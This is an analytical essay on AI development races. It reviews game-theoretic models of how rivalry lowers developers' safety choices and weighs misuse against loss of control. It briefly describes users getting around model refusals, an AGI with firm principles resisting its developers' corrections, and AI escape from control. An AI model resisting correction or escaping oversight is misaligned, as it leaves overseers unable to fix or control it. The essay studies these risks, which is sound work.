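A partly aligned AI might follow orders well enough for someone to cause a catastrophe with it, yet still have goals that could lead it to take over later. Current systems are somewhat like this. Developers train them to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals.

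The trade-off does not mean that alignment research is a mistake. Let m be the chance that people lose control of the AI, and q the chance that someone uses it to establish a tyranny if they don't. Then

chance of disaster = m + (1 − m) × q

With made-up values of 0.4 for m and 0.3 for q, this comes to 0.58. If better methods lower m to 0.1 and q stays the same, the total falls to 0.37, even though the chance of tyranny rises from 0.18 to 0.27 because there is more likely to be an obedient AI to misuse. The better methods would do more harm than good only if they also raised q above about 0.53. This comparison treats the two disasters as equally bad. People who consider permanent tyranny worse than extinction will be less willing to accept a higher chance of tyranny in return for a lower chance of extinction.

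### Laws and several overseers

Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence would need moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, just as a soldier is supposed to refuse an illegal order. Developers have taken some steps in this direction. According to *PowerBench*, Anthropic's policies prohibit helping with illegitimate concentrations of power, and OpenAI's prohibit the erosion of civic participation. *PowerBench* measures how much a model helps users who want to shift power, and whether this depends on who is asking, in which language, and whom the request affects.

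*PowerBench* describes a 2026 experiment by Piedrahita and colleagues in which eight models favoured democratic values and leaders, but became more favourable to authoritarian figures when the researchers asked in Mandarin. Even models developed in the United States did this. An AI whose principles change with the language of the question would not reliably protect a constitution.

Stronger principles would bring back the original problem. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that an AGI with a firm goal of resisting misuse would mostly succeed, because it would be more capable than the people trying to misuse it. But if its developers had misunderstood the law or trained the principles badly, it might resist their attempts to correct it just as successfully. And if it obeyed whatever law was in force, a ruler could change the law before misusing the AGI.

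The first developer might keep its power if its AI accepted changes only from a process that no single person controls. For example, a court, a legislature and an independent inspector might all have to approve any retraining. Governments similarly divide their armed forces so that no one commander can seize power. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* warns that dividing control of an AI works only if no single coalition can block every way of recovering control.

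Suppose the court, the legislature and the inspector can each order a shutdown, but all three need the same data-centre operator to carry it out. Anyone who controls the operator can then disable all three safeguards. If each body has its own means of shutting the system down, plotters have to defeat three separate organisations. Finding the smallest group that includes at least one indispensable member of every route to recovery is known as a hitting-set problem, and the arrangement is safer when that group is larger.

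Publishing a model's weights would also prevent any small group from having a monopoly, and it would let independent researchers look for hidden loyalties in the model. But anyone could then remove the model's safety training. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025) describes freedom as a narrow corridor between two dangers. AGI could strengthen surveillance and control until the state becomes despotic, or weaken the state's legitimacy until the state can no longer govern. Publishing the weights of a superintelligence would guard against despotism but might cause the state to collapse.

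Politics also offers some hope, because almost everyone, including most of the rich and powerful, would lose from an extreme concentration of power, so there should be a very large coalition against it. According to Qureshi's summary, Hadshar considers this a strong objection but replies that people may fail to coordinate even when nearly all of them want the same thing. Each official or investor might go along with a takeover because the others seemed to be doing so, much like the military units in a coup.

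Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung put more hope in governance than in technical methods alone, because many social measures would reduce the risks of both misalignment and misuse. These include independent risk assessments, clear liability for harm and anything that makes the race less intense. A developer can accept several overseers most easily when no rival is close behind. If a rival is three weeks behind, a developer that waits a month for a court, a legislature and an inspector to approve a change may lose its lead.

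## How does rivalry change the amount of caution a developer chooses?

A developer that skips a month of checks because a rival is three weeks behind gives up some safety for a better chance of finishing first. Economists studying this choice still start from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

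A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here e is the team's enmity towards the rival. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

### How much safety a lead can buy

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − d. Its two options are then worth:

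follower undercuts the leader: s − d

follower lets the leader win: s × (1 − e)

The follower undercuts when s − d is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e. The leader can therefore keep its safety no higher than

s = d/e

or 1, if d/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for any number of teams, with d as the gap between the best two.

If the lead is 0.2, enmity is 0.5 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the follower can win with a safety level just under 0.4. Winning would then be worth almost 0.4 to the follower, compared with 0.3 for losing. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.4, where winning and losing are both worth 0.2 to the follower. The leader still wins, but with a 60% chance of disaster. If enmity rises to 1, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With a lead of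 0.5 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader could be completely safe and still win.

This is the leader's best case. A follower that expects to lose anyway gains nothing by planning carefully, and if it prepared an even more reckless attempt, the leader would have to cut its own safety further to stay ahead.

The formula supports Aschenbrenner's view that a comfortable lead leaves room for caution. But the model takes the lead as given, so it leaves out the danger that trying to build a lead will provoke the rival. The formula also shows why talk of domination can do harm even if it is mistaken. A developer that expects the winner to rule over everyone else has an enmity close to 1, and it will take more risks to avoid losing than a developer that only expects to lose some customers.

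### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum. A higher maximum makes skill matter more relative to risk-taking, which makes the race safer. The table shows the chance of disaster when the maximum is 1, calculated from their formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
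|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row, teams are safest when they know nothing. Suppose two such teams have an enmity of 0.5 and are both completely safe. If one cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning is worth 0.5 more to it than losing, so this raises its expected payoff by 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra 0.01 risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The two effects cancel, so the team has no reason to cut. A team that knows it is level with its rival does have a reason, because a tiny cut could decide the race.

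Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities spread between 0 and 4, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

The finding about information has attracted the most criticism. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, studied rival states and found that public information about capabilities is usually less risky than private information. States drastically reduce safety when they learn they are close, but this tends to be outweighed by the drop in competition among states that learn they are far apart. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the 2013 paper, one reader objected that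 the teams in the model choose their safety once and never revise it. A company whose leaders came to believe their current work could be catastrophic might become much more careful, so learning about its own progress could reduce the danger.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) make the related objection in *Racing to Ruin* that a model in which everyone chooses once can't show what happens when rivals watch each other and respond. In their own model, two firms keep advancing until they decide to stop for good, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, there is a point beyond which neither will go, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will stop too. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, both may race until the disaster comes. When each firm thinks it fairly likely that the other is a fanatic who will never stop, every equilibrium ends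 in disaster.

These results conflict less than they appear to. Armstrong and colleagues study information about how close a rival is, which can tempt a team to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh study information about whether the rival has slowed down, which gives a firm a reason to slow down as well. A company in 2026 can learn a good deal about how close its rivals are from public rankings of models, but it has very little information about whether they have slowed down.

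Greater danger can make developers more cautious. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady pace. If the firms' capabilities get ahead of safety, they risk a disaster that would end both their profits. Racing is the only equilibrium when this risk is low, and restraint is the only one when it is high. In between, both are possible, and the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress until they release a product, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

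This is more hopeful than the 2013 model, but it assumes that both firms know how large the risk is. If they underestimate it, they may race in conditions where better-informed firms would hold back.

### Reckless even when disaster is far worse than losing

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) shows why developers may not be careful even if they fear a catastrophe much more than they want to win. In this model, each player decides how loosely to restrict a new technology. Looser restrictions make it more useful against rivals, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe that hits everyone. Unlike in the 2013 model, every player ends up with a working version, and the version with the loosest restrictions determines the risk.

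Suppose two developers start out very cautious. If one loosens its restrictions slightly, it adds a little risk but gains a much better chance of winning, so the other does the same. Once both are extremely reckless, a developer that becomes careful alone would lose the contest without making the world safer, because the other's system would be as dangerous as before. Extreme recklessness on all sides is therefore always an equilibrium, though there may be safer ones too.

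How safe the best equilibrium is depends on α, a number that measures how much a small advantage matters. With two players, one whose system is 10% stronger wins 57% of the time if α is 3, and 95% of the time if α is 30. Polborn gives an example in which risk rises in proportion to looseness. With N players and a prize worth π, where a catastrophe costs 1, the lowest chance of catastrophe they can sustain is

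1 ÷ [1 + N²/(N − 1) × (1 + π/N) ÷ (απ)]

The table shows the results when the prize is worth only a tenth of what a catastrophe would cost.

| Players | Small advantages matter little (α = 3) | Small advantages are nearly decisive (α = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39.2% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32.0% |

In the worst of these cases, each player's expected loss is about 0.39. If both had stayed very cautious, each would have had an expected gain of about 0.05. Not competing at all might be better, but a player that drops out still faces the danger from the other's system.

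Rivalry can reduce caution even when the developers are not equally ambitious. If one values winning more than the others do, its preferences alone determine how much restraint is possible, because the others match its level of caution to avoid falling behind. A single developer that overestimates the prize could therefore lower everyone's standards.

Polborn illustrates the choice with the Manhattan Project. Arthur Compton, one of its leaders, at first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk exploding the oceans. He later said he would stop only if the chance of destroying the earth was more than about three in a million. The calculated risk was slightly lower, and the project continued. Polborn calls such a precise limit "pure fantasy", because the physicists might have chosen the wrong model. One early hydrogen bomb had two and a half times its predicted yield because its designers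 neglected the effect of a lithium isotope. The players in Polborn's own model know how the risk changes as they loosen their restrictions, which no AI developer does.

### Are two rivals worse than ten?

In Polborn's table, the danger falls as players join, because a small advantage is less likely to beat many rivals than one. The fear of catastrophe hardly changes, since dying is as bad for each player however many others die too. But *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion in a model where firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the industry's resources are split among more firms, a larger share of the total goes to speed, and the risk rises.

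Polborn worked on both papers, and the difference comes from their assumptions. The earlier paper assumes that restrictions only reduce a developer's competitive strength, while the later one assumes that money and computing power spent on speed are not available for safety. The later assumption seems more realistic, since AI companies' safety researchers need the same chips as everyone else. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, this assumption also means that giving firms more resources can make them safer if there are only a few of them, because they can then invest in both speed and safety.

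*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also finds that total risk rises with the number of companies, but for a different reason. A catastrophe would destroy what every company has at stake, but each company counts only its own loss. With three companies, each ignores two thirds of the damage its speed might do. In most of these models, more rivals mean more danger, but in all of them adding a second developer creates the race.

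Gan also tries to measure how much rivalry speeds up development. In the paper's main scenario, three companies start with AI that can automate software engineering for AI research and race towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. If a common rule set the research speed that was best for the three companies together, development would take 69 months and the risk would be 4.1%.

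The calculation compares what a company loses from a month's delay with how much danger the delay removes. Each company discounts the future by 0.25% a month and counts only a third of the danger, so if it had no prize to lose, it would accept another month's delay whenever this reduced the accumulated danger by more than 0.75 points (3 × 0.25). At racing speed, another month would reduce the danger by 8.3 points, and the companies still don't wait. Only the fear of losing the contest can explain the gap between these two figures.

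Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, assumes that racing companies put half their computing power into research, and calculates how strong the contest must be to make them do so. The calculation doesn't measure real companies or provide evidence that they would race this fast at such a risk. It is useful to someone who already accepts that they would, because it shows that impatience and indifference to others' losses can't explain it.

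### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that better safety research can backfire when developers compete. They model two states that compete to use a powerful technology, such as an AI weapon. Each state's knowledge grows over time, and in every period it can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker one that it understands better, or wait. Once a state reaches the highest of three levels of knowledge, it can win without any risk. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing lowers a state's payoff by e, which represents the enmity between them.

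The table shows their example with an enmity of 0.3 and one state ahead at the start. The last column is calculated from the values they chose, for risks per attempt of 22%, 18% and 16%.

| Risk each time a state uses its most powerful version | What the states do | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Above about 20% | Both wait; if the follower catches up, both use a weaker version | about 4% |
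| About 17% to 20% | The leader uses a weaker version and the follower waits; if they are level, both use the most powerful one | about 9% |
| Below about 17% | Both always use their most powerful version | about 17% |

If researchers lowered the risk per attempt from 22% to 16%, the overall chance of disaster would be about four times as high, because the states would use the extra safety to pursue more power and speed, much as a driver with better brakes might drive faster. Once the states are using their most powerful versions at every stage, they have no greater risks left to take, so further safety improvements do make the race safer.

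Stafford and colleagues don't conclude that safety research is harmful. It is more likely to help between bitter enemies, who may already be using the most dangerous versions of the technology. They suggest that researchers could sometimes wait to share a partial advance until it has become a large one, or work on making a less powerful version safe enough to be attractive. Their figures describe the least dangerous equilibrium, and real rivals might end up in a more dangerous one.

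In the same model, Stafford and colleagues find that a race can be safer when the two sides are level, because a state that catches up can achieve the same performance with a version of its system that it understands better. In the 2013 paper, by contrast, a small lead leaves little room for safety. The most dangerous rival in Stafford and colleagues' model is one that is behind, hates to lose and has a system just good enough to win with. A rival gives up if it is so far behind that even a reckless attempt would probably fail, and it waits if enmity is moderate.

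This makes it hard for a leader to judge how large a lead is safe. As the lead grows, a cautious rival may become desperate before it gives up. Stafford and colleagues wrote about states, and a company that falls behind has choices that a state may lack, such as selling itself to a competitor or making a different product. Enmity is a more reliable guide to safety than the size of the lead, because in both models more enmity never makes a race safer.

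### What people did in a race game

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested some of these ideas on people. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished, and matched them in pairs. Each person played a company in a technological race and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. The table gives the points a player earned in a round.

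| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with the most steps won 100 points, and players who tied got 50 each. But anyone who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

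A little recklessness can greatly raise a player's expected score in this game. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 90%. Two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize and has only a 10% chance of a setback, for an expected 99 points. But if both always choose Unsafe, each can expect fewer than 7 points. When the maximum risk is 10%, two players who always choose Unsafe can expect 61 points each, so recklessness was hardly a mistake in that group.

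From the second round on, players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 90% or 60%, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted, before collecting the data, that people would play more safely at 90%. Players' general willingness to gamble, which the researchers measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Players chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time, when the maximum was 10%. But the researchers added that group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two, so the difference may partly reflect who took part.

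The clearest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after a rival had chosen Unsafe as after the rival had chosen Safe. A player who would otherwise have been equally likely to choose either would therefore choose Unsafe 65% to 70% of the time. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it more often later.

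The evidence about falling behind is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed analysis, when both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and the effect of position was not significant in three other versions of the analysis. In the two simplest versions, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. In the detailed analysis, the pattern also reversed among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, who were more likely to repeat it when they were ahead.

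Choosing Unsafe moves a player forward, so someone who is ahead may be there because of earlier risks. This makes it hard to separate the effect of being ahead from a player's existing tendency to take risks. The researchers also looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against treating them as proof of cause and effect. A new experiment could separate the two explanations by placing some players behind at random.

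*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeated the game with frontier language models in place of people and found the models' strategies were more extreme. Companies that hand more of their decisions to AI might therefore behave differently from the human players.

### From players to companies

The participants could earn a bonus of at most £5 in about 20 minutes. They had no board or regulator, and they had no reputation to lose because they played anonymously against a stranger. Any of these might make a company more careful than the participants were. But a company could also lose billions of dollars in investment by coming second, which might make it less careful.

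The setback in the game also differs from the kind of disaster AI developers fear because it affected only the player who had taken the risks. A player could avoid it entirely by always choosing Safe. A careful AI company can still be harmed if its rival builds a dangerous system, so it may decide that it has little to gain from being the only careful one. It may even hurry to finish before a less careful rival, a motive that Stafford and colleagues include in their model but that the experiment left out. The pressure on real developers could therefore be stronger than the pressure on the players.

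War games come closer to real decisions, because people can negotiate, spy and make threats as well as choose a speed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues published strategic lessons from simulated AI races in 2025. In the game that Katzke and Futerman cite, lagging states went to war, which is consistent with the idea that laggards are dangerous. War games are good for finding moves that a simple model leaves out, but less good for measuring the effect of rivalry, since that would require the same people to play the same scenario without a rival. Players also know that organisers designed the scenario around a race, and may race because they think the exercise calls for it.

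Imitation is the result most likely to apply to companies, because it doesn't require an unusual willingness to take risks and fits what economists have found in many other repeated games. But the players saw each other's choices after every round. An AI company can see when a rival releases a model and read its safety framework, but it usually can't see which tests the rival skipped or how long it waited. It has to guess, and a company that wrongly suspects its rival of taking less care may take less care itself, which would give the rival a real reason to do the same.

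## Does racing make sense if the winner may not keep the prize?

If a company has to guess how careful its rivals are, it is already racing, but it could have chosen not to. Not racing looks better if the winner is likely to lose its power to thieves, an attack or the system itself. How much better depends on how its rivals would respond and whether holding back would make anyone safer.

### RAND's game

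Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, study this choice for RAND as a game between two countries. Each country decides, without knowing the other's decision, whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate, which means putting less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one country then gets AGI first. The payoffs depend on four numbers:

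- A is the value of being first.
- B is the value of being second, which is above zero because the second country can still adopt the technology.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace finishes first when its rival accelerates. It is below 0.5.
- c is the expected harm to each country if either of them accelerates, whether from misuse, war or an AGI that nobody controls.

Two countries moving at the same pace have equal chances. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, and being first is worth A − B more than being second. Acceleration therefore pays if

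(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

When this holds, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries accelerate. When c is larger, it is a coordination game in which mutual restraint is also stable.

With made-up values of 100 for A, 20 for B, 0.3 for x and 10 for c, the left side is 0.2 × 80 = 16. This exceeds 10, so both countries race. The table gives one country's payoffs for this case and for one where being first is worth only 60.

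| | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **A = 100: country keeps to the baseline** | 60 | 34 |
| **A = 100: country accelerates** | 66 | 50 |
| **A = 60: country keeps to the baseline** | 40 | 22 |
| **A = 60: country accelerates** | 38 | 30 |

### A prize that may not last

A likely loss of power could easily reduce A this much. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*, treat attack by rivals, loss of control and the end of democracy at home as three barriers that a winner has to get past. A winner with an 80% chance at each barrier gets past all three only 51% of the time. If failure leaves it no better off than second place, being first is worth about

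0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60

The gain from accelerating alone is then 0.2 × 40 = 8, which is less than the cost of 10, so mutual restraint becomes stable. With the other numbers unchanged, any value of A below 70 has this effect.

These figures are illustrative and change only A. If a rival steals the system or catches up, the second country also does better, so A falls and B rises. Values of 80 and 40 would give the same result as 60 and 20. A company that expects its own government to seize its system also has less to gain, but the government would still be racing for the whole prize.

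Loss of control is more complicated because it would hurt both countries. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the system escapes, regardless of who builds it or how carefully, and that both countries then suffer equally. The gap between A and B falls from 80 to 40, whether the escape is a setback or the end of humanity. The severity of the escape affects only c, and only if acceleration makes an escape more likely. If acceleration adds ten percentage points to the chance of losing 100, c is 10. If the loss would be 1,000, c is 100.

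The bad equilibrium remains even when the prize is less valuable. In the lower half of the table, a country whose rival races still gets 30 by racing and only 22 by holding back. It suffers c either way, so racing is the best reply to racing whenever first place is worth more than second.

This result assumes that a second racer adds no danger, which Abraham and colleagues list among the model's limitations. Suppose instead that the harm rises from 10 to 20 when both countries race. With A at 60, a country facing a racer would get 20 by racing and 22 by holding back, so restraint would be best whatever the rival did. With A at 100, it would get 40 by racing and 34 by holding back, so it would still race. A second racer probably adds some danger, if only because the leader feels more pressure to hurry, but nobody has measured how much.

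Restraint is also easier to sustain in a version of the game where the countries choose again every round until AGI arrives, and each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. A country that breaks the truce then has a head start for only one round. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in that round, and both paces have the same payoff in the meantime, the head start is worth 1.6 instead of 16. The country still suffers the full loss of 10, so restraint can hold even when A is 100. It breaks down if AGI has more than a 62.5% chance of arriving before the rival can respond, as it might in the last weeks of an intelligence explosion. The threat also fails if the rival can't tell that anyone has accelerated.

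### How much trust restraint needs

In a coordination game, a country has to judge how likely its rival is to hold back. Call that chance q. With RAND's payoffs, a country that chooses once does better by holding back if

q > (0.5 − x) × (A − B) ÷ c

If A is 60, a developer must be more than 80% sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. If A is 40, it must be only more than 40% sure. If A is 100, the formula gives 160%, so no amount of trust is enough. Further doubts about the prize can therefore be useful even after the game has stopped being a prisoner's dilemma, because they lower the trust needed for restraint.

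*The Manhattan Trap* calls this kind of game a trust dilemma, and its example needs much less trust. The table gives one state's payoffs.

| | Rival refrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State refrains** | 10 | 0 |
| **State races** | 2 | 1 |

This table corrects the matrix printed in the paper by treating the first number in each cell as the column player's payoff. By the usual convention, the first number is the row player's payoff. Under that reading, a state that refrained while its rival raced would get 2, but it would get only 1 if it raced too. Restraint would always be best, so the matrix would not match the trust dilemma that the paper describes.

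With these payoffs, a state should refrain if it thinks its rival has more than a one in nine chance of refraining too. This is why Katzke and Futerman think a treaty could work even if verification were far from perfect. But they chose the payoffs to illustrate a type of game, and in RAND's game with A at 60, which is of the same type, the threshold is 80%. Calling the situation a trust dilemma therefore doesn't settle whether two suspicious governments could trust each other enough to refrain.

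The same paper explains why a state might race despite a serious risk of catastrophe. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one and either lose control of it or have the United States at its mercy. Katzke and Futerman assume that states put their own survival first and therefore consider subjection as bad as extinction. On that assumption, building halves the United States' risk of the worst outcome, so it builds.

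Fairly small changes in these assumptions would reverse the decision. The United States would hold back if it put the chance of China building superintelligence below 10%, or if racing added more than ten percentage points of risk from war or a coup at home. It might also hold back if it considered extinction worse than subjection. If a Chinese project had the same 10% chance of losing control, the 20% risk would consist of a 2% chance of lost control and an 18% chance of subjection. The United States would then hold back if it thought extinction was more than 2.25 times as bad as subjection.

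### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts with the game as supporters of racing see it, then changes the payoffs one argument at a time. The table shows each actor's payoffs.

| | Both refrain | It races alone | Both race | It refrains alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| With the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
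| With doubts about dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| With the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

One danger of racing is that it leaves less time for safety research. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study systems at each level of capability before stronger ones replace them. Some safeguards are political, such as an agreement that keeps the loser from starting a war, and these can't be hurried to match the technology.

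The first developer of superintelligence may not achieve dominance. Beating rivals may take a very large lead in capability, which theft and sabotage would narrow. An intelligence explosion could create such a lead, but only at a greater risk of losing control of the AI.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to focus on the order of the payoffs rather than the exact numbers. But their doubts about the prize don't remove the incentive to race by themselves. In the third row, racing alone is as good as mutual restraint, and racing is still better if the rival races, so an actor that suspects its rival might race should race too. The game becomes a stag hunt only in the last row, where they add the benefits of cooperation.

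A slightly stronger doubt about the prize would have been enough, because racing alone would then be worth less than 3. The last column should arguably change too. If the winner can't dominate anyone, the payoff for a country that held back should be above 0. If it rose above 1, holding back would be better even if the other country raced. But a country that held back might still suffer from the winner's mistakes, so its payoff might not rise that far.

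Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race against a rival that will race whatever happens. They think no such rival exists, and that racing would help to create one. In 2025 they could point to modest government spending on frontier AI and to researchers who still moved freely between countries as signs that no real race had begun. Trump's promises in September 2026 to keep racing weaken that evidence, but a promise to race does not prove that a state will race whatever happens.

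### When a pause is in a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a catastrophe must be for selfish states to pause. In its model, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses takes no risk but is less likely to win. A safe victory is worth 1. The loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the winner takes everything when W is 1. In a catastrophe, both states lose C, which can be larger than 1.

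The results in the table are calculated from the paper's formulas for two equally capable states. This assumes capability matters enough that a state wins 82% of the time if it races while the other pauses.

| Winner's advantage (W) | A mutual pause is stable if C is above | Pausing is best even against a racer if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.9 |

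Between the two limits, the states are in a coordination game. If the winner's power were unlikely to last, the prize would be smaller, which would lower both limits. The limits in the last column exist because a state that pauses still has some chance of winning, and of winning safely. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if both states race and about 12% if one pauses.

A lead can undo a mutual pause. Suppose C is 2 and the winner takes everything. Two equal states could both pause. But if one is well ahead, the other might have a 12% chance of winning when both pause and a 38% chance when it races alone. The trailing state then races, while the leader still prefers to pause.

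The model favors restraint by assuming that when both states "pause", one of them still gets superintelligence, without any risk or any loss from the delay. Real states would have to give up the benefits for years, and nobody can promise them that the result would be safe. Two of the seven authors also work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until it can be built safely. The formulas still show what a state has to believe before it will pause.

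### When the catastrophe drops out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of a shared catastrophe will not stop a race at all. In this model, two rivals are ready to deploy AGI. Let π be the chance that it is aligned, V its value, I the cost of deploying it, and D the harm to each rival if it is misaligned. If the winner takes everything, the choices are worth:

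deploy first: π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

let the rival deploy first: −(1 − π) × D

The rival's AGI is just as likely to go wrong and would do just as much harm, so D appears in both lines. Subtracting one line from the other cancels D and leaves π × V − I. A rival deploys if this is positive, no matter how bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose π is 0.5, V is 80, I is 10 and D is 100. Deploying is worth −20, so each rival would be better off if AGI did not exist. But waiting is worth −50, so both hurry to deploy. If D is 1,000, deploying is worth −470 and waiting −500, so the advantage of deploying is still 30. Tan calls the cases where deploying is worth less than zero but more than waiting the "suicide region". With these values of π and I, it covers V between 20 and 120 when D is 100, and between 20 and 1,020 when D is 1,000.

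Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which the prospect of destruction deters an attack because a state that doesn't attack survives. Waiting is then worth 0 instead of −50, so with the other numbers unchanged, a first strike is better than waiting only if V is above 120.

D cancels out, but the prize doesn't. With V at 80, deploying first is worth the cost only if the chance of alignment, and so of keeping the prize, is above 12.5%. It also isn't worth the cost if the follower can catch up and take 40% of the value, because V would then have to exceed 100. Doubts about keeping the prize can therefore stop a race even when fear of disaster can't. Unfortunately, 12.5% is a low threshold, and a developer will have spent most of its money before deployment. If the remaining cost were 1 instead of 10, a chance of just over 1% would be enough.

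### Does holding back change anything?

Tan attributes the disagreement with RAND to timing. RAND's countries choose before the race begins, while Tan's rivals are already in it. Tan's rivals are therefore in the right-hand column of RAND's table, where the other side has accelerated and a country suffers c whatever it does, so the harm cancels out there too.

It stops cancelling out if the rival might also wait. Let r be the chance that the rival deploys if one doesn't, and suppose that both get 0 if nobody deploys. The advantage of deploying first becomes

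π × V − I − (1 − r) × (1 − π) × D

With the numbers above, deploying makes sense only if r is above 40% when D is 100, or above 94% when D is 1,000. A worse catastrophe makes restraint more attractive unless, as Tan assumes, the rival is certain to go ahead. Tan and the advocates of restraint disagree mostly about r and only slightly about how dangerous AGI is.

This is also why a high enough risk leads to restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, although their two firms share any disaster, just as Tan's rivals do. If the leader stops, the danger shrinks until the follower catches up, so restraint has an immediate benefit. But a race is still possible even if safety research advances almost as fast as a firm can race.

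At the other extreme, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes that a state's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. The formula leaves out catastrophe, so any state that slows down for safety loses security, and a prisoner's dilemma follows. The paper justifies this on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger while misalignment is a future one. Some governments may well think this way, but the formula assumes their view and so can't be evidence for it.

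Tan's assumption seems most realistic at the very end of a race, when each side has a system ready and no time to negotiate. It fits 2026 less well, because governments can still influence whether their rivals race. In RAND's repeated game, too, a truce is hardest to keep when AGI could arrive before anyone can respond, so states that intend to hold back have good reason to arrange a truce early.

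### When rivals believe different things

The countries in RAND's model agree about the prize and the danger, but real rivals may not. Suppose one country doubts that the winner would keep its power and puts A at 60, while the other is confident and puts it at 100. The confident country accelerates whatever the other does. The doubtful country expects this and accelerates too, because it gets 30 by accelerating and only 22 by holding back. One confident country is therefore enough to start the race, much as one developer that overvalued winning set the level of caution for everyone in Polborn's model.

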